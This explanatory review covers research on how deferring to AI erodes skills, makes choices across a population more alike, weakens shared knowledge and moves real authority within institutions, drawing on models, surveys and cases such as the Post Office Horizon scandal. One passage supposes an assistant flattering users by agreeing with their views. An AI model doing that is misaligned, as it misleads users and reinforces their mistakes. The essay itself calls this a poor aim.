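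Even when beginners learn quickly, a population can settle into either lasting expertise or lasting reliance on AI. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) presents a model in which people learn fastest when they have no skill, and they copy colleagues who get better results, whether or not those colleagues use AI. A population of experts takes up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than expert work, which has a value of 1. Once everyone relies on AI, they return to unaided work only if someone who gives it up can regain enough skill to be worth copying before going back to AI. In the main example, this happens only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below 0.32.

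If people relearn twice as fast, that figure rises to 0.49. How quickly skills fade doesn't affect it, though faster fading makes it easier for a population to tip into reliance. So retraining the officers who gave up the software would do more to keep the bank's option of going back than slowing the loss of skill among those who still used it.

A temporary advantage can also have permanent effects. Lambiotte simulated a period in which AI was temporarily twice as valuable, for example because of low prices. Every simulated population went back to working mostly without AI when the period lasted 15 units of time, but none did when it lasted 17 or more. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, the threshold is roughly four months. Lambiotte did not calibrate the model against data, so this figure is only an illustration.

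Other forces can leave only one lasting outcome. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) assume that AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar work. If this effect is stronger than the erosion of skill, the population settles into a stable mix of people who use AI and people who don't. Tracking each person's skill also changes the result. If everyone is assumed to have the average skill, there are two lasting outcomes when the value of AI is between 0.33 and 0.92. If people have their own skill levels and keep their habits for long enough, that range shrinks to between 0.79 and 0.96, because those who still work unaided stay in practice and remain worth copying.

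A tipping threshold is therefore a real possibility, but it depends on how people learn and whom they imitate. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), which models gains as well as losses from AI, describes irreversible decline as a modelling hypothesis and an open empirical question, and that description fits all these results.

### New skills, schooling and practice

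People who stop doing one thing often get better at another. A loan officer who no longer calculates ratios might spend the time visiting borrowers and get better at judging their honesty. Park and colleagues tested a version of the model with two skills, in which people put all the time they saved on one skill into the other. Total skill rose modestly when AI could do only one of them, but both skills collapsed when AI could do both. This is a reasonable warning about relying on AI for everything, but the model assumes a fixed list of skills and leaves out new ones that people may develop because AI exists, such as managing a team of AI agents.

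Schools can also teach skills that adults no longer need at work. In the simulations by Park and colleagues, newcomers replace 2 per cent of the population at each step and arrive with the average skill, so a less skilled population produces less skilled newcomers. When newcomers always arrived with a skill of 0.5, the decline was slower but the outcome was similar. Neither this model nor Huang and Vishnoi's allows for schools using a tool to teach better. The classroom studies cited by Margondai and colleagues, in which calculators improved students' skills, would be hard to reproduce with equations in which delegating can only reduce skill.

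The equations also mostly omit people's desire to stay good at something as a reason to practise. Pianists practise even though most will never play as well as the pianists on recordings, and a loan officer might assess some files herself out of professional pride. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), an employer can invest in workers' skill by keeping them involved in AI-assisted cases, and workers also practise when the AI fails. Their skill stays above zero even if the employer leaves everything to the AI in both periods of the model. But a more reliable AI gives them fewer chances to practise, so a bank with very reliable AI would have to create those chances deliberately.

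### From skill to power

None of these models includes power. An officer could lose most of her skill but keep her influence over lending, or the reverse. To connect skill with power in Dahl's sense, a model would need to include who has the right to overrule the AI and how much the outcome changes when they overrule it.

A model of how people lose agency would also need to include which options the AI tends to favour. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the AI's work differs from a person's only in how good it is. Two systems with a skill of 0.8 are therefore interchangeable, even if one favours large farms and the other small ones. A bank whose loan officers can no longer assess farms themselves might switch between them to save money, and change which farms get loans without anyone there deciding to.

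## Whether effects on individuals cancel out or add up across a population

When individuals defer to AI, the effects change a whole society if they mostly go in the same direction, or if they erode something everyone relies on, such as shared knowledge. Otherwise they may largely cancel out. For example, if half of a country's lending software favoured large farms and half favoured small ones, every loan officer could defer to it without changing the overall pattern of lending.

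### A thousand analysts

Suppose 1,000 analysts face the same choice between two defensible options, A and B, and would split evenly if they worked alone. Each consults an AI and chooses the option it favours 86 per cent of the time, the rate that Herdağdelen and colleagues found in their coin-flip trial. If a separate coin flip decides which option each analyst's AI favours, about 500 analysts will choose A. Chance will typically move that number by about 16 in either direction, as it would if the analysts had flipped coins themselves.

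Now suppose that every system leans towards A. About 860 of the 1,000 analysts will choose A, although each defers exactly as much as before. The difference comes entirely from correlated deference, which an experiment on individual analysts could not reveal. Anyone able to reverse the shared lean could move about 720 analysts from A to B.

Leans can fail to cancel even when there are several suppliers. Suppose three companies each supply a third of the analysts, and each company's system is equally likely to lean either way, independently of the others. There is a one in four chance that all three systems will lean the same way, in which case about 860 of the 1,000 analysts will choose the same option. Otherwise, two systems will lean one way and one the other, and the analysts will split about 620 to 380. Most people use one of a few assistants, so a society's choices could become lopsided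 by luck even if the companies' systems had nothing in common.

Individual choices can get worse even when the overall split stays balanced. Suppose option A suits farms in dry regions and option B suits farms in wet ones. If analysts choose by independent coin flips, about half will still pick A, but many of them will be picking it for farms in wet regions.

Independent leans also distort the total if the analysts would not have split evenly on their own. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 analysts would have chosen A, but the AI's lean settles the choice for 72 per cent of all analysts, to match the 86 per cent figure, and the rest decide for themselves. Only about 556 will then choose A, because leans that favour A and B equally often pull the result towards an even split. So even uncorrelated deference can make a society's choices less responsive to what its members think.

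### When voters copy one source

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved what scholars now call the jury theorem. Suppose voters choose between two answers, each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they err independently. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

For example, a lending committee of 11 people votes on whether a borrower will repay, and each member is right 60 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, the majority will be right 75 per cent of the time. As Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, explains, independent people err in different directions, so their errors tend to cancel. That stops working as more members ask the same AI and copy its answer:

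| Members who copy the AI | Majority is right, if the AI is right 60% of the time | Majority is right, if the AI is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 70% | 82% |
| 5 | 62% | 81% |
| 6 or more | 60% | 80% |

If the AI is no better than the members, copying it makes the committee worse. Once six of the eleven members copy it, the AI decides every case. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, copying helps, but the committee does best when only three members copy it, because the other eight can still correct some of its mistakes.

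Larger groups have more accuracy to lose when their members all copy the same AI. A majority of 101 independent voters, each right 60 per cent of the time, would be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all copied an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time, each voter would become more accurate, but the majority's accuracy would fall to 80 per cent. The loss would be smaller in practice because real voters are never fully independent. They read the same news and share some of the same prejudices.

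Spiro credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with formalising the concern about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many institutions use the same algorithm and therefore make the same errors. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject about one good applicant in 3,000. If they all adopt the same software, which makes this mistake only 10 per cent of the time, each employer makes fewer mistakes, but all five reject one good applicant in ten.

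### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Spiro gave 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three older models from competing companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors that always rise and fall together. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If N equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of r, their average is about as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

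N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models, so someone who consults all three learns only slightly more than someone who consults one.

However, the correlation probably overstates how far the models share a bias, because Spiro measured all their errors against the same outcomes. Two people who give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads will always be wrong by the same amount and in the same direction, even though neither is biased. Spiro cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but a fair comparison would need people and models to answer the same questions.

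Combining forecasts from copies of one model can also add little accuracy. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market in which ten agents running the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent.

Using different companies' models may help less as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one dataset. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. People who copy more accurate models could still be better off overall, because those models make fewer mistakes, but asking a second AI would be less likely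 to catch the mistakes that remain.

When most AI models disagree with a test's official answer, the official answer may be wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models took a test of more than 12,000 questions, and all of them missed the same 160. In a few cases, all or nearly all of the models chose the same "wrong" answer, and some of this agreement came from flaws in the test.

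### Time as a river

Looking at shared errors won't identify all the leanings that models share, because some questions, such as how to reply to a testy colleague, have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied open-ended requests of this kind. They had each model answer 100 requests from real chatbot conversations, 50 times each, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score.

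When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in China and the United States, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

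In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these similarity scores look more alarming than they should. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and usually a length and style, which raises their score. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues studied scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Some convergence remains after this correction, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

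The river metaphor supports both sides of the dispute. Jiang and colleagues reported that models' answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two main groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues put a similar request to 15 newer models and found one dominant idea, the river, in 80.5 per cent of the answers, along with many rare ones. In the older models' answers, the river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. The report of two main groups was therefore wrong, but most answers still used the same metaphor.

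People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so the models may reflect a human habit. Nobody knows whether they do, because neither team has a reliable sample of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers online but decided not to use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

Even an AI that adds no new ideas could make people's choices more alike by suggesting the most popular answer more often than people would choose it themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 per cent of people writing alone would choose a river as their metaphor, while an AI suggests it 80 per cent of the time. If 72 per cent of people take the AI's suggestion and the rest choose for themselves, the river's share will rise to about 69 per cent, and the share of all other metaphors will fall from 60 to about 31 per cent. This is harmless for metaphors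 but could matter a good deal for careers or investments.

### Whether people's own work becomes more alike

Similar answers from AI affect society only if people adopt them. In the best-known experiment on this, Doshi and Hauser (2024) offered some writers story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative than those written without AI, but the stories were also more similar to one another. Each writer therefore had a good reason to use the AI's ideas, even though doing so narrowed the range of stories readers got.

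Denton and colleagues say evidence is mounting that AI encourages people to converge on common ideas. But much of this research concerns creative work, where people may care less about keeping their own idea than they would in a decision about their marriage or savings.

Spiro looked for the same effect in forecasts on Metaculus, a website where many people predict public events. The study covered 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People's forecasts moved towards what the AI models predicted, but they also moved towards what eventually happened. After allowing for that, Spiro found no clear influence from AI.

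This result is only slightly reassuring. The study had about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled and were more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer. Spiro also took each question's first recorded forecast after 1 February 2023, before any of the three models existed. People could have copied earlier systems with similar leanings, but the test is weak evidence of how people use AI now.

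Spiro also compared the subjects on which people and models made their largest errors. The two patterns of error were already similar before ChatGPT's release, which could mean that models learned their biases from human writing. If so, replacing human judgement with AI might do more to preserve old shared errors than to create new ones. But the comparison used only five subject categories, so the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

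### Whether competition and personalisation can help

Competition between AI models makes people's choices less correlated only if the models favor different answers, and the evidence on errors and metaphors suggests that they often don't. Companies train their models on much of the same public text and in similar ways. Still, the models' answers are far from perfectly correlated, and when two popular assistants disagree on a question, competition could keep a society's choices more varied.

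Schaeffer and colleagues changed the request, asking the models to avoid clichés or to imagine what other models would write and do something else. Among answers that could be sorted by idea, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise.

Personalisation might also make an assistant's influence vary between users, because each user's history and instructions change what the model receives. A farmer who has told her assistant that her land is dry may not get the same advice as a neighbour by the river. But personal details could change the wording and examples while the advice still favours the same choices. If an assistant drafts an apology for every user, naming the right colleague in each one makes little difference to the overall pattern.

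Flattery would probably make people's choices less correlated. An assistant that agrees with what each user already suspects will push different people in different directions, preserving some of the variety that a more principled assistant would reduce. This is a poor reason to want flattery, since people would keep their differences partly by keeping their mistakes. But it shows that making an assistant better for each user is a separate aim from keeping a population's choices varied.

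### Losing knowledge that people share

People could lose shared knowledge even if their AI systems had different biases. A doctor who works through a puzzling case finds out what is wrong with her patient, and may also learn something about the disease that she passes on to colleagues. If an AI makes the diagnosis for her, the patient may be better off, but she misses the chance to learn about the disease, and other doctors have less to learn from.

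Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) modeled this idea mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. Each person needs general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and specific knowledge about her own situation. Her effort produces a private answer about her situation and also adds a little to everyone's general knowledge. In the main version of the model, AI supplies only private answers.

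General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases appear and markets change. If X is the stock of general knowledge, measured by the precision of the community's best estimate, it changes from one period to the next as follows:

next X = 1/(V + 1/(X + L))

Here L is the new knowledge that everyone's effort adds, and V measures how much the world changes between periods. If V is 0.1 and X is 5, people have to add 5 units each period to keep X at 5. If they stop making an effort, X falls to 3.3, then 2.5, then 2.

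People decide how much effort to make by weighing it against what it adds to their own success. General knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, because a doctor who understands diseases can learn more from examining a patient. Accurate AI makes effort less worthwhile, because the doctor would get most of the answer without it. Nobody considers how their effort benefits others, just as no traveller in Ithaca considered what one fare did for the railway. Better AI therefore reduces effort, which reduces general knowledge, which makes effort even less worthwhile.

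### When a decline becomes a collapse

The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly people's effort responds to the gain from a little more effort. In the model, a self-reinforcing collapse is possible only if this elasticity is above 4. At an elasticity of 4, a 10 per cent fall in that gain would lead people to cut their effort by about a third.

The threshold of 4 comes from comparing the effort people make with the effort needed to maintain general knowledge when it is already close to zero. If the stock of knowledge halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people still make half their earlier effort, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, their effort falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

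Above 4, two lasting outcomes are possible, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model of one person's skill. A society that starts above a threshold of general knowledge settles at a high level, while one that starts below the threshold eventually loses all its general knowledge. More accurate AI raises the threshold. Beyond a certain accuracy, every society eventually loses all its general knowledge, however much it started with.

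If the elasticity is below 4, this trap cannot occur, but general knowledge still settles at a lower level each time AI improves, and it approaches zero as the AI's private answers approach perfection. With or without the trap, people end up worse off once AI passes a certain accuracy, because the loss of general knowledge outweighs the benefit of better answers.

The losses are severe in the model because it assumes that specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge. This assumption fits a doctor who has to interpret an AI's findings, but it fits a patient much less well, since the right pill will help her even if she knows no medicine. As AI agents carry out more decisions, people may need general knowledge mainly to check the agents' work.

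### What happened to Stack Overflow

Programmers used to post many of their problems on Stack Overflow, a public website where other programmers answered them. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), which found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar websites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. The decline has continued since. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

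This is what we would expect from their model. A programmer who asks an assistant gets an answer in private, so no public page remains for the next person with the same problem. The comparison with other websites and regions makes it unlikely that programmers had fewer problems.

Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may instead have moved to private chats, company documents and AI companies' training data. In that case, less knowledge would be public, but the total would not have shrunk. The Stack Overflow figures cannot show whether this happened, because they cover only public posts.

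If a programmer's solution ends up in a private chat with an AI assistant instead of on Stack Overflow, she has still done the thinking and kept her skill. But other people can use her solution only if the AI company trains on it and the assistant reproduces it. They also lose the chance to see several programmers disagree about the best answer, which could show readers that more than one answer was defensible.

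One website is also a narrow basis for a claim about society. Programmers took up AI assistants early and can test an answer in seconds. Denton and colleagues write that researchers speculate about a wider effect, in which people who get answers on demand will contribute less to shared knowledge.

### The unmeasured number, and knowledge that AI produces

Kallel and El Louadi's most important criticism is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. They expect it to vary widely. Doctors and lawyers have to keep up their training because of licensing rules, legal liability and their reputations, so they may reduce their effort only a little. Someone who learns about pensions only to choose one may stop learning as soon as an AI can choose for her. A single figure for the whole economy would hide these differences, and collapse could be a real danger in one field but unlikely in another.

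The measurement Kallel and El Louadi propose would not by itself show whether a field is above the critical value. They define elasticity as how strongly effort responds to AI accuracy, whereas the figure of 4 in the original model refers to how strongly effort responds to what a person gains from it. If researchers observed that effort fell by some percentage when a better assistant arrived, they would still have to work out how much the assistant had reduced the gain from effort.

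Kallel and El Louadi also object to the assumption that AI produces no general knowledge. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has given biologists a large body of knowledge that anyone can use, and AI has contributed to mathematics and weather forecasting. AI could also increase the public knowledge that people's effort produces as a by-product, for example by helping a doctor publish a report on a difficult case. And people might spend the effort they save on harder problems that produce more shared knowledge.

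In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues consider AI that produces general knowledge, so the stock of general knowledge never falls to zero. If AI adds 1 unit per period in the example above, with V at 0.1, the stock settles at about 2.7 even if people make no effort. But more accurate private answers still lower the stock by discouraging effort, because the extension treats the AI's contribution as fixed. If that contribution grows as AI improves, as Kallel and El Louadi suggest it might, general knowledge could rise instead.

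This is a strong objection to the prediction that knowledge will vanish, particularly in fields such as mathematics where a computer can check the results, but a weaker answer to the worry about agency. A medical discovery by AI can help every patient even if no doctor understands it, but people will then depend on AI to tell them when it applies and whether an alternative would suit them better.

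Kallel and El Louadi's other criticisms are weaker. They object that the model divides knowledge into two fixed kinds and so, like Park and colleagues' model, leaves out new skills, but new skills would not necessarily replace the particular knowledge people had lost. They also say the model predicts that AI's recommendations will get worse as human knowledge declines. In the original equations, however, the AI stays just as accurate, and people lose out because they lack the general knowledge to use its answers.

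Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that including overlapping generations, which the model leaves out, would change its conclusions about stability. Older doctors who learned to diagnose without AI can teach younger ones, which should at least slow the decline. But this works only as long as hospitals keep training doctors that way.

### Who pools the knowledge

In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, long-run welfare can be higher if a regulator makes AI advice less accurate. If general knowledge has already fallen too far, the regulator would first suspend the advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi doubt this is feasible, since no company wants to make its product worse and countries would struggle to agree on a limit.

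Both papers are more favourable to better ways of sharing what people learn, such as open archives and professional communities. In the model, sharing knowledge among more people always improves welfare and makes collapse less likely. But this protection is incomplete because its benefits grow slowly. Once a community is very large, it must roughly square the number of people who share knowledge to withstand AI that is twice as accurate.

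AI can pool what people know, but the effect on learning depends on how many systems do the pooling. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues) compares local systems, trained on nearby or specialised information, with one global system. In the model, local systems reliably improve what people learn, and replacing them with a global one makes learning worse on at least one subject. An assistant that absorbed every programmer's private solutions might therefore preserve much of the knowledge that no longer reaches Stack Overflow, but it might also give them all the same advice on questions where they would once have disagreed.

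## Whether decision-making power moves away from people in institutions

Courts, government agencies and companies use appeals, audits and second signatures so that one person's mistake doesn't become the final decision. These checks could stop a bias that many AI systems share from spreading through a society. They could also fail together if the people who run them rely on the same systems as everyone else. We can tell which is happening by asking who could overrule a system, how often they did so, and whether the outcome changed.

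### The right to decide and the knowledge to use it

The person entitled to make a decision often has little influence over it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss can always reject her subordinate's proposal, but if he knows much more than she does and they want roughly the same things, she will usually do better to approve it.

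In their model, the boss's expected gain, before subtracting the cost of looking into the matter herself, is:

EB + (1 − E)eαB

Here B is what her best option is worth to her, and E is the probability that she learns enough to pick it herself. e is the probability that the subordinate learns enough to propose his own favourite, and α is the share of B that she can expect from his favourite. His proposal determines the choice with probability (1 − E)e.

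Suppose a bank manager oversees lending software that always has a recommendation, so e is 1. Let B be 100 and α be 0.9. Her expected gain is 50 + 45 = 95 if she reads half the files and 90 if she reads none, so reading half is worthwhile only if she values the effort it takes at less than 5. If α were 0.6, the expected gains would be 80 and 60, and reading half would be worthwhile for any effort she values at less than 20. The better the software usually serves her, the less reason she has to read the files, and the more decisions the software makes. If an update then lowers α to 0.6, she won't find out from files she doesn't read.

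Bosses approve more proposals unread when they have too many subordinates, face urgent deadlines or share oversight with other bosses. Aghion and Tirole argue that good organisations accept some overload, because a subordinate who expects to get his way puts more effort into his proposals. Software doesn't need that encouragement, so a bank that overloads the people who check its software loses control without getting extra effort in return.

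### Convictions based on computer records

In the British Post Office scandal, the people with formal authority had almost no information of their own. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 local post office operators and staff of crimes such as theft and false accounting. The main evidence was shortfalls in the records of Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu. The courts had to decide how far to trust a computer, although Horizon was not AI and made no recommendations.

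Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless there was evidence that it didn't. The accused had to find that evidence, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the data that could have supplied it.

Juries could have acquitted the sub-postmasters, and a few did. But many defendants pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, so no court examined the Post Office's Horizon software in their cases. In 2019, a High Court judge heard detailed expert evidence in a civil case brought by 555 sub-postmasters and found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. In 2024, Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once. The courts always had the power to reach a different result, but they didn't have the information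 they needed to use it until after people had gone to prison and some had died.

Misplaced trust in computers was only part of the cause. The Post Office investigated and prosecuted many of the cases itself and failed to disclose problems with Horizon that would have helped the defence. The presumption therefore strengthened an organisation that already had considerable power over the people it accused.

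### Risk flags without reasons

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or ordered them to repay large sums. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

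An official could clear a family that the model had flagged, but it is unclear how often this happened. She was not told why the family had been flagged, so she could not check whether the reason was a good one. She would also have known about the flag before she opened the file.

The scores affected which families faced scrutiny, but people were responsible for much of what happened next. Under the tax authority's reading of the law, parents who could not document a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit. The highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. Fraud teams also picked some targets without the model. If officials had ignored every score, different families would have suffered under the same harsh rule. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

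### Judges who went their own way

Judges in Kentucky were much less deferential. A 2011 state law required them to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without a money payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. A judge could depart from the default by recording a reason, even a very brief one. The economist Megan Stevenson examined the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using data on more than a million criminal cases.

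If judges had always followed the default, about nine in ten defendants would have been released without having to pay. Fewer than a third were released this way at the first bail decision. The law noticeably changed decisions at first, but judges returned to their old habits over the next few years. The share of defendants who got out of jail before trial rose only slightly.

These judges had formal authority and kept most of the real authority. They could see the charges and form a view without the score. They also stood for election, so they had reason to fear blame if someone they released committed a serious crime. Their independence was not always good for defendants. A later study by the economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores.

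Kentucky is good evidence that an institution can adopt a system without deferring to it. But the scores there came from a short checklist, without any supporting argument. An AI assistant can write a persuasive case for its recommendation. The analysts in the coin-flip trial heard such arguments and usually went along with them.

### Recent cases in government

The evidence on newer AI systems in public institutions is less systematic, and much of it consists of single cases. In 2023 a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT draft a law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He revealed this only after the council had passed the law unanimously. The other councillors probably lost little power, since the law was short, they could see what it did, and any of them could have proposed changes. A long tax bill would be harder to check. In 2025 the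 United Arab Emirates announced plans to use AI to draft laws and suggest amendments to existing ones, which could leave the people who approve them as overloaded as the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model.

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors such as invented quotations. They later told a senator that a law clerk and an intern had used AI to help with the drafts, which went out before the usual checks. Lawyers in the cases had spotted the errors. One judge issued a corrected ruling that reached the same result, so the AI may have had little effect on who won that case. Courts have an advantage in catching such errors because the losing side has a strong reason to read the ruling closely. But lawyers can catch an invented quotation much more easily than a draft that favours one of two defensible readings of the law.

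The same year, staff from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used AI to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. ProPublica reported that the system flagged more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation and wildly overestimated the value of some. Department staff could reject the AI's suggestions. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, but this doesn't show how many the department would have kept if the AI hadn't flagged them. Whoever wrote the AI's instructions had decided what counted as essential to veterans' care, and the department's own staff might have decided differently.

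### More supervisors, with more to supervise

Companies are giving many employees what looks like more authority. In April 2026 a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. In the cases it examined, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*. The report found no consistent pattern in how this changed the skills workers needed.

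A supervisor has real authority only if she has the time and knowledge to disagree. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company, where employees use AI unusually heavily, were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. These tools could restore some control by directing people to the outputs that most need checking, but employees would then depend on the tools to identify those outputs correctly.

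Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. As Faisal explains in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), the researchers chose the companies for their variety. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

One company introduced an AI tool for approving documents and hoped its reviewers would get through twice as many. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, says that some reviewers then finished a document in two minutes while others still took more than ten. Managers considered giving out gift cards to speed up the slower ones. The reviewers could still overrule the tool, but review times don't show how often they did. The fast reviewers may have been skilled, or they may have stopped reading the documents, in which case the company was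 considering rewarding people for giving up their real authority.

AI can also move power from employees to their managers by giving managers more information. Huxiu describes supervisors who start the day with an AI-written report on each employee's workload and errors, and can immediately ask why someone slowed down in a particular hour. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this raises E, the probability that the boss is informed. She can then overrule her staff more often, which gives them less reason to work out proposals.

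Some employees gained power by keeping information to themselves. A legal assistant called Mark wrote better letters with AI than his colleagues, and when two partners at his firm asked how, he didn't want to share his methods. An executive at another company found that staff wouldn't say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend it walking their dogs. But employees seldom benefited openly. Where interviewees said who benefited from a use of AI, 55 per cent of uses raised the company's output, 19 per cent cut its costs and 7 per cent directly benefited employees.

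Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two had abolished jobs and laid people off because of automation. This gives some support to the argument by Kulveit and colleagues that people lose influence when institutions need them less. Five companies had also dismissed employees who firmly resisted AI. An employee who could be fired for refusing to use a system is less free to ignore it than the formal rules suggest.

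Overruling a system can be difficult even when the rules allow it. The technology executive Tony Bader argues in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that human oversight becomes a formality if managers have to defend every departure from an algorithm's recommendation. That is plausible, but the piece gives no figures on how often managers overrule such systems. Kentucky's judges also departed from the default often, even though they had to record a reason.

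Companies can also take authority back from AI. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey of organisations that use AI agents. The share that let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75 per cent in July 2026 to 56 per cent in August. A change this large in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered, but it is still evidence against the idea that companies only ever give AI more authority.

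### Who gains the power

When a loan officer starts signing whatever the software recommends, her power over lending passes to whoever can now change the results. In most of the cases above, power passed to another group of people. The Post Office gained power over its sub-postmasters, DOGE gained some over the veterans' department, and supervisors gained some over their staff. These shifts can be very harmful, but humanity as a whole does not lose power through them.

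Some of them may even make institutions more democratic. Kentucky's elected legislators wanted more defendants released without payment, but judges largely frustrated that goal. If the judges had deferred to the scores, power would have moved from individual judges to the legislature. People who think the law was wise might reasonably have preferred that.

Power can also pass to the AI's developer. If thousands of banks use one company's model, the company could change lending across a country by adjusting how the model weighs small farms against large ones, which no single bank could do. But the company may not know that its model is biased toward small or large farms. In that case, it has the power to change the lending pattern but isn't using it, and nobody has chosen the pattern. Banks could reduce the company's power by testing models from several companies before they buy, as long as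 they still employ people who can recognize a good loan.

The hardest case is one in which nobody oversees the combined result. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that when different organisations' AI agents deal with one another, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. Suppose a bank's agent refuses loans to shops without flood insurance, and an insurer's agent refuses to insure shops without a loan. Either company could change its rule, but each might find its own rule sensible and not notice that the two together had kept every new shop in the town from getting a loan or insurance.

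Reid and colleagues distinguish settings by how much governance the AI agents share. A single company can correct all of its own agents. Companies that share a marketplace can agree on rules for it. On the open internet, where no authority governs all the agents, any remedy may need public infrastructure or collective action. Humanity as a whole could therefore lose power without anyone in particular gaining it, but people could regain that power by building institutions able to act. The report is an analysis of risks and doesn't show that such a loss has already happened on a large scale.

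### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about who should make decisions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. Their reasoning resembles the case for driverless cars. They think that if AI can be shown to prevent disasters better than any person, refusing its help would be irrational or even unethical.

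Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had argued in February for handing decisions over to AI when lives or safety are at stake. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended human agency. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

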